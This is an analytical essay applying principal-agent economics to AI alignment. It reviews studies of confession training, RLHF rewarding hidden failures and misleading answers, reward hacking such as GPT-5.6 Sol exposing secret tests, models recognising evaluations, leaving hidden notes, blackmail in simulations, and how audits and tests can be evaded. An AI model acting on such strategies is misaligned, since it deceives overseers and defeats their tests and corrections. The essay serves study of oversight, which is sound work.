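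Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, obtained confessions without rewarding them. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which a model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully says whether its answer was right. They then gave it longer tasks with a second objective, such as sharing a user's location, and told it to keep that objective secret. When questioned, the trained model almost always admitted having a secret objective, whereas the original model always denied it. The trained model made false admissions in at most 1 per cent of cases, and it pursued the secret objectives as successfully as the original. The experiment shows that a habit of admitting errors can carry over to new situations, but the secret objectives were instructions in the model's prompt, not aims it had acquired in training.

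Dietz and colleagues object that both methods train the same parameters that the model uses for its normal work, which could in theory harm its performance. They instead train a small set of extra parameters to review the model's answer honestly, and switch them on only after the model has answered. They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that earlier researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. The reviewer flagged 96.6 per cent of the answers that exploited a flaw and cleared 95.3 per cent of the rest. An ordinary Llama model reviewing the same answers flagged only 46.1 per cent of the exploits, which suggests that the reviewer drew on information inside the model that wasn't in the text.

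Half the answers in that test were exploits. If only 5 per cent had been exploits, nearly half of the reviewer's flags would have been false alarms at the same error rates.

False confessions are common in some models. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, when answering 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5 per cent. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that confession rates among 14 models with implanted quirks varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model with no implanted quirk also produced a detailed confession, mostly shaped by the question.

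A true confession can also be evasive. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a 2026 study of reward hacking, includes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a temperature converter to satisfy a faulty test. In its reasoning, the model considered a trick for passing the test and wrote that it "feels like cheating". It then told the user that the code preserved the test suite's "calibration expectation" of 210°F for 100°C, without admitting that this broke the specification. A judge that checked only for literal falsehoods might accept such a report.

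Penalising models for what they report can also make the reports less useful. *hacktrace* (2026) compared two penalties for cheating during the training of coding models, one based on self-reports and the other on a detector trained on the models' behaviour. Cheating ended up at about 1 per cent under both. But under the self-report penalty, the average cheating score for honest solutions that passed the tests rose to 0.30, compared with 0.007 under the detector penalty, so the developer increasingly penalised honest work. The models also produced fewer honest passes under the self-report penalty, 16.8 per cent compared with 21.5 per cent, though with only seven pairs of runs this difference could be due to chance.

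## Raters who see only part of what the model did

Confessions are useful because the people who rate a model's work rarely see everything it did. They may see only a final answer, or a log written by the model's own commands. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches a model under these conditions. Its theory is the closest counterpart in machine learning to the economics of falsified evidence.

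### What the model learns to maximise

In their model, an agent produces a sequence of events s with a true value G(s). The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log, and holds a belief B(s′ | o) about how likely each sequence s′ is to lie behind it. The rater's estimate of the value is the average over those possibilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′).

The rater's comparisons follow the usual RLHF formula, with these estimates in place of true values. Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything. If each sequence always produces the same log, and the developer has unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs. Training then maximises the average of G_obs, written J_obs, instead of the average true value, J.

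Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the agent's work, counting zero whenever the rater doesn't, and let E⁻ be the same for underestimates. Lang and colleagues define two faults in an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) by comparing it with the truly best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺ and J_obs are both higher. The agent looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more.
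- **Overjustification:** E⁻ and J are both lower. The agent corrects an underestimate, but does less valuable work as a result. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that when RLHF selects a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy has at least one of these faults. This follows from J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻. The worse policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must also be higher. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

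### Hiding a failed installation

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only the log, and the agent can suppress error messages. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a hidden failure is worth 1 less to the user than a visible one. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks the agent is as likely to have hidden a failure as to have never tried installing CUDA.

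| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA not attempted | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |

An agent that leaves errors visible does work worth 3.5 on average, and the rater estimates that value correctly. If the agent suppresses errors, the average value falls to 3, but the rater estimates it at 4.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to suppress errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation.

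A more suspicious rater would prevent this. If hidden failures are worth r less than visible ones, hiding benefits the agent only if the rater's probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r), here 5/6. But suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The agent should then stop after the drivers, for a value of 1, because trying CUDA is worth −2.5 on average. But a rater who sees a drivers-only log and is 90 per cent sure that the agent hid a failure values that log at −4.4, which is below −2.5. RLHF then trains the agent to attempt the installation in full view to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

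### When no level of trust is right

In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a mathematics library. The default log records only failures, so it looks the same whether NumPy installed successfully or the agent never tried. The agent can also produce a detailed log, which the user would rather not see. Compared with stopping after Python, success with the default log is worth 5, success with a detailed log 4, and failure −1. Each attempt succeeds half the time.

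The rater's estimate depends on how likely they think it is that a silent log means success.

| Agent's choice | True average value | Estimate if the rater says 10% | Estimate if the rater says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try NumPy with the default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Try NumPy with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Don't try | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The agent learns to produce the unwanted log if the rater's trust is below 30 per cent, and to skip the work and take the credit if it is above. RLHF never trains the agent to produce the default log, which is what the user wants, at any level of trust. An agent that does nothing always gets the silent log, while one that tries gets it only half the time.

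### When feedback reveals the true values

A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could try to correct for them, much as a developer who knows how much agents fake can subtract that amount from their scores. Lang and colleagues show that this works only in some cases. The developer learns from feedback how the rater's estimates differ between logs. If two sets of true values lead to the same differences, they produce identical feedback, and the developer can't tell them apart however much data they collect.

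Let B be the matrix of the rater's beliefs, and let Γ be the matrix that converts a reward for each state into a value for each sequence. Feedback determines the true values, up to a constant, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

This means that any change in the rewards that alters the value of some sequence also alters the rater's estimate for some log.

The condition holds in the NumPy example. The silent log is ambiguous, but the developer can work out the value of skipping NumPy from other logs that involve the same states. If the rater gives a quiet success a 10 per cent chance and values the silent log at 0.5 more than skipping, a quiet success must be worth 5 more than skipping.

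The condition fails in the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether the agent left errors visible or suppressed them. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the developer can learn only the average of their values from the feedback. A reward of 10 for each case fits the feedback exactly as well as −90 with errors visible and 110 with errors suppressed. If the reward model happened to learn the second pair, the developer would train the agent to suppress errors.

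Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated rater in four versions of these examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while the corrected version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that when the condition holds, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the values.

Finding out what real raters believe is harder, since nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling beliefs about the features that matter for the reward, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a feature-based belief model. *RLHS* (2025) instead simulates hindsight to give the rater a better view.

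### Fixed beliefs and free concealment

The theory differs from costly falsification in two main ways. First, it has no explicit falsification cost. The user's dislike of hidden failures lowers the agent's reward only to the extent that the rater suspects one. The agent can suppress an error at no cost but can't forge a success message, so the example is a case of partially verifiable information. The agent would leave errors visible if suppressing them cost it more than 1 per attempt.

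Second, the rater's beliefs don't change as the agent learns, whereas the principal in Kartik's model of costly lies expects exaggeration and allows for it. Lang and colleagues note that if raters knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J.

The two examples suggest that experience could help real raters, but not always enough. If raters discovered that the trained agent hides every CUDA failure, they would value a drivers-only log at −5. A visible failure is worth more, at −4, so another round of training would stop the hiding. In the NumPy example, raters who learned that silence means skipped work would push the agent to produce detailed logs, which still isn't what the user wants.

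Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, combine this theory with auditing. A second model, the monitor, reads everything the agent did and describes any deception. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's claim, and the agent pays a penalty if the claim holds up. With a perfect verifier, they prove that the agent will be honest if

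average penalty > rise in (J_obs − J),

where the right side compares a deceptive policy with the best honest one. In the CUDA example, the rise is 1.5. A penalty just above 1 would be enough, because hiding errors raises the agent's score by only 1, so their condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Their monitor also reads everything at no cost, so it has no reason to stop looking, unlike the auditor in an inspection game.

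In experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, Li and colleagues report that their method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0 per cent more than the strongest alternative. With the method, models also completed 15.3 per cent more search tasks and 39.8 per cent more shopping tasks without deception. The gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent.

### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

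Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a similar idea on people. They trained models for two tasks and asked people to judge answers written by the models before and after RLHF, without saying which model had written each answer.

In the reading comprehension task, a version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a version of Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write their own tests. Each task used 250 questions.

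The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
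| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong judgements before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong judgements after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The last two rows cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they compare how convincing the wrong answers were. The judges put in no less effort; in programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

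The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' tests. In one case, its wrong program passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The original model's wrong program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests but often failed the judge's first test.

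Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more persuasive.

### A replication with the missing text restored

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the reading experiment's code. The reward models saw the question, the answers and the argument but not the story, so they couldn't check whether an argument was true. The code also cut the training stories so short that the model being trained couldn't have worked out the right answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98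 per cent of the time.

They then reran the experiment with the general reward, using Llama 3.1, complete stories and a step-by-step reasoning prompt. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model and prompt but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward increased.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. That would justify hiding the story from the reward model, but not from the model being trained. With the story hidden from both, arguing more persuasively was almost the only way for the model to earn more reward. The original reading experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when honest improvement is nearly impossible, but weak evidence about RLHF in general.

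The replication by Chandna and colleagues also left out the human study, the runs with the task-specific reward and the programming experiment, although they found that the code cut off about a third of the programming prompts. They restored the story to both models at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from restoring it to the reward model, which is the part of the change that would test Lang and colleagues' theory.

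Other studies from 2025 have mixed results. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top rating, a 48 per cent increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The fact that both increased doesn't by itself show how much of the higher rating came from misleading language.

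*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studies models that answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but doesn't work. It compares six public models after training on example answers and again after training on preferences. The models faked slightly less often after preference training, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lang and colleagues argue that their theory also covers this kind of preference training, but it predicts faking only where faking earns better ratings. Six models are also too few to rule out a moderate effect.

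### A capability score that depends on how evaluators count cheating

Models can also exploit the software around an automated test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this environment-level exploitation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem in June 2026 while measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests. In another, it extracted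 source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counts detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given here |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Each method implies a different answer to what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may understate its ability. Counting it as success assumes that it could have, and puts the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

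Every method counts cheating that METR didn't detect as success, so even 11.3 hours is not a safe lower limit. More runs of the same tasks would narrow the confidence intervals, but wouldn't show what the model could have done without cheating or how much cheating METR had missed.

The choice of method also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is about 24 times as long. METR turned to other evidence, including OpenAI's own benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks.

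METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was obvious enough to detect. It warned that if future models appeared to misbehave much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. METR had some reason for concern, because OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

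### What the experiments say about the economic models

The reading experiments fit the prediction that scores can rise without any improvement in quality when faking is easier than honest improvement. Wen and colleagues' model improved its arguments but not its answers when most of the story was missing. Chandna and colleagues restored the story, and their model's answers improved. METR's result fits Frankel and Kartik's argument that scores are less informative when agents differ in their ability to fake and the evaluator can't observe that ability. METR didn't vary the stakes, so its result doesn't show whether higher stakes increase cheating.

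None of these studies measured what faking cost the model, so they can't test the more precise predictions, such as how steeply a reward can rise or how far to raise a pass mark. The 14.3-point rise in approval for programming isn't enough to infer that cost, because a low cost with a small reward could produce the same rise as a high cost with a large reward. METR's cheating rate is just as hard to interpret, especially since METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect it.

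In simulations, Lang and colleagues varied the penalty for hiding errors and the rater's suspicion, and in the CUDA example the agent switched to honesty exactly where the theory predicted. A developer could similarly train copies of a language model with different gaps between the reward for an apparent success and the reward for an admitted failure. The smallest gap at which the model starts to fake success would be an estimate of its falsification cost. This estimate would apply only to that model, that environment, and the tricks the model had found during training.

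## Assumptions that change when the agent is trained rather than hired

Principal-agent theory assumes that the agent already has fixed preferences, works for pay, may turn the job down, and responds to the contract in whatever way best serves those preferences. Training changes all of these assumptions. It also gives developers ways to test honesty that employers lack. An employer cannot, for example, copy a worker, pay each copy differently and see which ones start to cheat.

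### Does the reward become what the model wants?

In the economic models, a contract changes what an agent gains from each action but not what the agent cares about. A bonus for test scores doesn't change how much a teacher values money or free time. In training, the reward changes the AI model's parameters, and so may change whatever in it functions as preferences. The contract therefore partly creates the preferences that the economic models treat as fixed.

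One view goes further and treats the model's motivation as the contract itself. Training builds the terms into the model, so the developer doesn't offer them and then enforce them. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, whereas designers could in principle give AI agents reward functions that prevent shirking, so nobody would need to monitor them. But the reward function would have to be complete, because even a model that doesn't dislike work may skimp on whatever the tests miss.

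The view also assumes that the model comes to want what the reward measures. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes this, arguing that reward strengthens whatever processes in the model led to it, and that trained agents will not primarily value reward itself. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens its ability to recognise and seek rubbish, but doesn't teach it how good a clean room is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known example in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level, learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

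*When is reward ever the optimization target* replies that training can produce a model that plans to maximise reward, even though the training algorithm cannot plan. Evolution can't plan either, but it produced people who can. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the misbehaviour of current models increasingly resembles "fitness-seeking", a family of motivations centred on doing well in training and evaluations.

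Reward hacking alone can't show whether a model seeks reward. A model might rewrite tests to get reward, or because training has strengthened the habit of rewriting them. *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* adds that even a model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" could have several motives. Højmark and colleagues propose testing for reward-seeking more directly by giving two copies of a model different beliefs about which actions earn reward. If the model seeks reward, each copy should follow its own belief, whereas copies acting from habit should behave the same way.

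Whether a trained model seeks reward or acts from habit affects which economic results carry over. Suppose a developer tells the model that it will now audit a fifth of its answers. A reward-seeking model might become more honest immediately, as an economic agent would, but a model acting from habit would carry on as before until the developer trained it again.

### Work without wages or refusal

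A model in training can't turn down its contract, so the reward only has to make the intended behaviour the model's best choice. In the first coding example, the developer had to pay 10 for careful work that cost the agent 4. In training, the reward is just a number, so the developer loses nothing by setting it at 10 or at 1,000.

Results that depend on the principal wanting to save money therefore no longer apply. The buyer in an earlier section ordered fewer units from an expensive supplier to avoid overpaying a cheap one, but a developer has no such reason to ask for less work. Results about faking still apply, because a steep reward can encourage faking whether or not it costs the developer anything. Agency rents would matter again if a deployed agent could keep something valuable, such as money or computing power.

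A model can still decline a task, but training can reward or penalise declining like any other action, as it did for the solver in the auditing experiment.

### Incomplete contracts and the broken vase

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) accept that rewards will always have gaps and ask how people cope with gaps in their contracts. They begin by comparing what causes the gaps in each.

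| Why contracts leave things out | Parallel in reward design |
|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee every circumstance | Designers overlook side effects |
| Drafting takes time and money | Engineering takes time and money |
| A court could not verify the term | Nobody yet knows how to make a system learn it |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| A third party will settle disputes | A third party will fill in the reward |
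| One side gains from the gap | Designers withhold information on purpose, or the system tries to preserve its reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker with the same contract would walk around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the worker's contract includes implied terms. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed.

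"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation as a loss. The paper considers programming the community's norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract. The right action also depends on the circumstances. If a robot is carrying boxes of urgently needed medical equipment, for example, breaking a vase in its path may not matter. According to the paper, external penalties such as damages or lost business seem hard to transfer to AI, but guilt and shame have a natural counterpart in a term that lowers the system's own assessment of an action.

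The prediction has become easier since 2019 because language models learn from text in which people discuss such norms. The second step is harder. In the earlier temperature converter case, GPT-5.6 Sol evidently recognised the norm against cheating but still did not report honestly.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if it does well on a reward that differs from what people want. A strongly strategic system might also withhold information to influence how designers revise its reward. They suggest that people might have to "buy out" such a system by giving it a reason to accept the change, which would restore something like the participation constraint. They also suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human guidance could signal good aims, if a badly aligned system loses more from correction than a well-aligned one. They describe these ideas as speculative.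 Training could destroy the signal, because a developer who rewards requests for guidance will get them from either kind of system.

### When training misses a profitable fake

Principal-agent theory assumes that the agent considers every available action and chooses the best one, but reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. Suppose a fake that would raise the model's reward appears in one attempt in a million. In a training run of 100,000 attempts, it has a 90 per cent chance of never appearing, so the model may stay honest even if the scheme is not incentive compatible. In a run of ten million attempts, the fake is almost certain to appear, and once it succeeds, training makes it more common.

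The assumption that an agent finds its best response doesn't hold in general for trained agents, though it can become more accurate as training continues. Hadfield and Koh describe pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level, possibly because they explored too little and discarded strategies too early. A developer can't rely on limited exploration to keep a language model from finding a trick, because the model may have read about the trick in its training text and may try it without first discovering it by chance.

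Training can also make a model behave in ways that look strategic even if it doesn't plan at all. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give an example from digital evolution. Researchers tried to prevent simulated organisms from reproducing quickly by checking their reproduction rates in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce quickly except in those episodes. Similarly, some weeds evolve to look like crops, so farmers don't remove them.

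### Rare audits with enormous penalties

Since a model cannot go bankrupt and penalties take no resources to impose, very rare audits might be enough under the deterrence condition. Suppose an undetected fake earns 1, honest work earns 0.6, and the developer detects 1 per cent of fakes and gives each a reward of −F. A fake then earns 0.99 − 0.01F on average, which is less than 0.6 when the penalty F exceeds 39.

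However, training responds to individual attempts, not directly to this average. If the model produces 200 fakes, there is about a 13 per cent chance that the developer detects none of them, in which case training reinforces every one.

| Share of fakes detected | Penalty must exceed | Chance that 200 fakes all escape |
|---|---|---|
| None | No penalty is enough | 100% |
| 1% | 39 | 13% |
| 5% | 7 | 0.004% |
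| 10% | 3 | Less than one in a billion |

The table assumes that every fake is equally likely to be caught. In practice, an audit may always catch some tricks and never catch others. If it catches one trick in a hundred, the average detection rate across tricks is still 1 per cent, but a model that settles on one of the other 99 will never be penalised. Penalties then train the model to use the tricks that the audit misses. Kovařík and colleagues cite a related result from OpenAI, in which a model penalised for showing deceptive reasoning eventually learned to hide the signs while continuing to misbehave.

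The training procedure may also weaken a large penalty, because some procedures limit how far any one result can change the model. If a procedure treats every reward below −10 as −10, a fake in the example earns 0.89 on average, however large the nominal penalty is.

Becker's policy of rare detection with severe punishment minimizes enforcement costs, but it is a poor guide to training. Raising the detection rate from 1 to 5 per cent lowers the necessary penalty and also gives the model examples of failed fakes early enough for training to discourage faking.

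### Trials, resets, transcripts and staged cases

Developers can make up for some of this with tools that employers don't have. They can run the same model thousands of times. If it fakes once in 200 attempts on average, a thousand trials have a 99.3 per cent chance of including at least one fake. They can also reset the model after each trial so that it can't use what it learned to pass the next one. Resetting works only if nothing carries over between trials. Hadfield and Koh mention that a Claude model, expecting to lose its memory during safety testing, tried to leave hidden notes for its future instances.

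Full transcripts reveal steps that a final answer leaves out, and staged cases with known answers show how often a model lies. But these results apply to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there. Suppose a model lies in 10 per cent of the cases it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as staged. If it recognises nine in ten staged cases, the developer will measure a lying rate of 1 per cent.

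All these tools therefore depend on the model behaving the same way in tests and in real use. Kovařík and colleagues show how much this matters using the example of a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, 10,000 real uses. A misaligned assistant gains 1 each time it writes insecure code in real use, and nothing otherwise. The tests expose any insecure code. The third row of the table applies their reasoning to an invented recognition rate.

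| Misaligned assistant | Chance that the tests expose it | Insecure programs if released |
|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code 1% of the time, without strategy | Over 99.99% | 100 |
| Plans ahead but can't tell tests from use | 63% | 10 |
| Is certain it is in real use 1% of the time, and never certain of a test | None | 100 |
| Always knows which is which | None | 10,000 |

In the second row, the assistant's best plan is to write insecure code about once in a thousand attempts. The tests expose many misaligned assistants and restrain those that pass. *Friend or Foe* (2025) describes the same two effects in a 2024 economic model of testing. In that model, the principal gets the best possible outcome with enough tests if the AI can't tell them from real tasks. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies similar games, in which a simulator may test an agent several times before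 release and releases it only if it never misbehaves.

Under Kovařík and colleagues' formula, the assistant is restrained even more strongly if it gains something from honest use. If honest work is worth even 0.2 per cent as much to it as sabotage, its best strategy is never to write insecure code. The tests then find nothing, but they still deter it from writing such code.

This protection fails in the third row, where the assistant misbehaves only when it is certain that a task is real, so extra tests never catch it. This plan is the assistant's best option even if it is certain in only about one in a thousand real uses. Kovařík and colleagues add that tests can't deter harm that the evaluator wouldn't notice, which is again the case of zero detection.

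### Can models tell tests from use?

Recent models can often recognise tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time. Among the commercial models, the newest in each family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked inside six models and found that all of them represent test prompts differently from ordinary ones.

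A model that can recognise a test may not change its behaviour as a result, and *EvalDetectBench* measures only the ability to recognise one. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Claude 3.7 did change its behaviour. It had read that a high biology score would prevent its release and planned to give some wrong answers, but then decided that this was probably a test of ethical behaviour and gave the right ones.

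Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced such reasoning through the training of OpenAI's o3. During one stretch of capabilities training, which included no alignment tests, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in one rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. This reasoning also affected how often the finished model misbehaved. They warn that if a model behaves well because it believes somebody is watching, it may stop when it believes nobody is.

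This makes successful safety training hard to interpret. OpenAI trained o3 to consult a set of rules against scheming, and the rate of covert actions in its tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. OpenAI cautions that the model may also have become better at recognising tests. In one test of whether o3 would falsify a log, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent after later training, while written reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or only to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model's silence about being in a test is not evidence that it is unaware of the test.

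Making tests more realistic helps. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. To measure how realistic these tests were, they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. They also searched its reasoning for references to grading or oversight.

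| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 29.06% |

Williams and colleagues also compared forecasts from replayed conversations with what models did after release, which tests the condition directly. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so 7 times. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better on average than assuming the rates would stay the same.

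The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap more to differences between the replay software and the live system than to changes in what users asked. Replay also can't show how a model would act in situations that past users never created, so developers still need staged tests for rare and severe failures.

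### When the principal is also a model

In many AI systems, a supervising model divides a task among other models and combines their results. Rauba and colleagues argue that developers should treat such systems as principal-agent problems whenever the models have different information and conflicting goals. A supervising model could read everything its agents did, but it can process only a limited amount of text at once, and checking every step would defeat the purpose of delegating.

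They interpret scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, as moral hazard when a model secretly works against its principal now, and as adverse selection when it hides its aims to win trust and act on them later. They concede that the boundary between the two is unclear because nobody has defined when an AI system enters a contract, and they suggest treating public release as that moment.

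Rauba and colleagues answer three objections:

- **Models may not be rational.** They reply that developers train models to optimise objectives, so the assumption suits models better than it suits people. But a training process that optimises a reward can still produce a model that doesn't pursue it, like the agent that ran to the right instead of seeking the coin.
- **Better technology could remove hidden information.** They reply that models may increasingly reason in internal representations that nobody can interpret, and that monitoring will remain costly. This reply is stronger, since it doesn't depend on what the model wants.
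- **Economists' remedies may not work on AI.** They reply that a designer can restrict what agents are able to do or give them incentives to behave well. Restrictions can work whatever an agent's goals are. Incentives are less certain, because a model that is no longer in training may receive a promised reward only as words in its prompt.

The case for conflicting goals also relies heavily on simulated scenarios, such as ones where models that faced replacement blackmailed officials. These scenarios show that models can behave this way, but how often they would do so in deployment depends on whether they behave the same way there as in tests.

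## Assumptions that change when the agent is more capable than the principal

People often hire agents who know more than they do, such as doctors and lawyers, and usually gain from it. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), economist Robin Hanson asks why far more capable AI agents should be different. He was responding to AI researcher Paul Christiano's description of two ways people could gradually lose control of AI. In the first, AI systems pursue whatever people can easily measure. A police force run this way might reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. In the second, influence-seeking systems spread until people can no longer correct them.

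### Hanson's challenge

Hanson expects the losses from delegation to grow roughly in proportion to its benefits. An agent that does twice as much may waste twice as much or keep twice as much for itself, but the principal is still better off. Christiano's fear would come true only if losses grew so much faster than benefits that people ended up far worse off than before. Hanson knows of no support for this in research on agency.

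Economists have found that delegation is harder when agents can hide more, are harder to replace or can coordinate more easily, and when results are noisier. According to Hanson, they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, and still predict modest agency rents. He suspects that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better choosing more capable advisers. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI is radically different bears the burden of arguing for that view.

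With AI, however, all else may not be equal. A more capable model may be harder to monitor, and copies of one model may coordinate easily. Both would make delegation harder, according to Hanson's list. But copies are also easy to replace, which would make delegation easier.

### Christiano's reply

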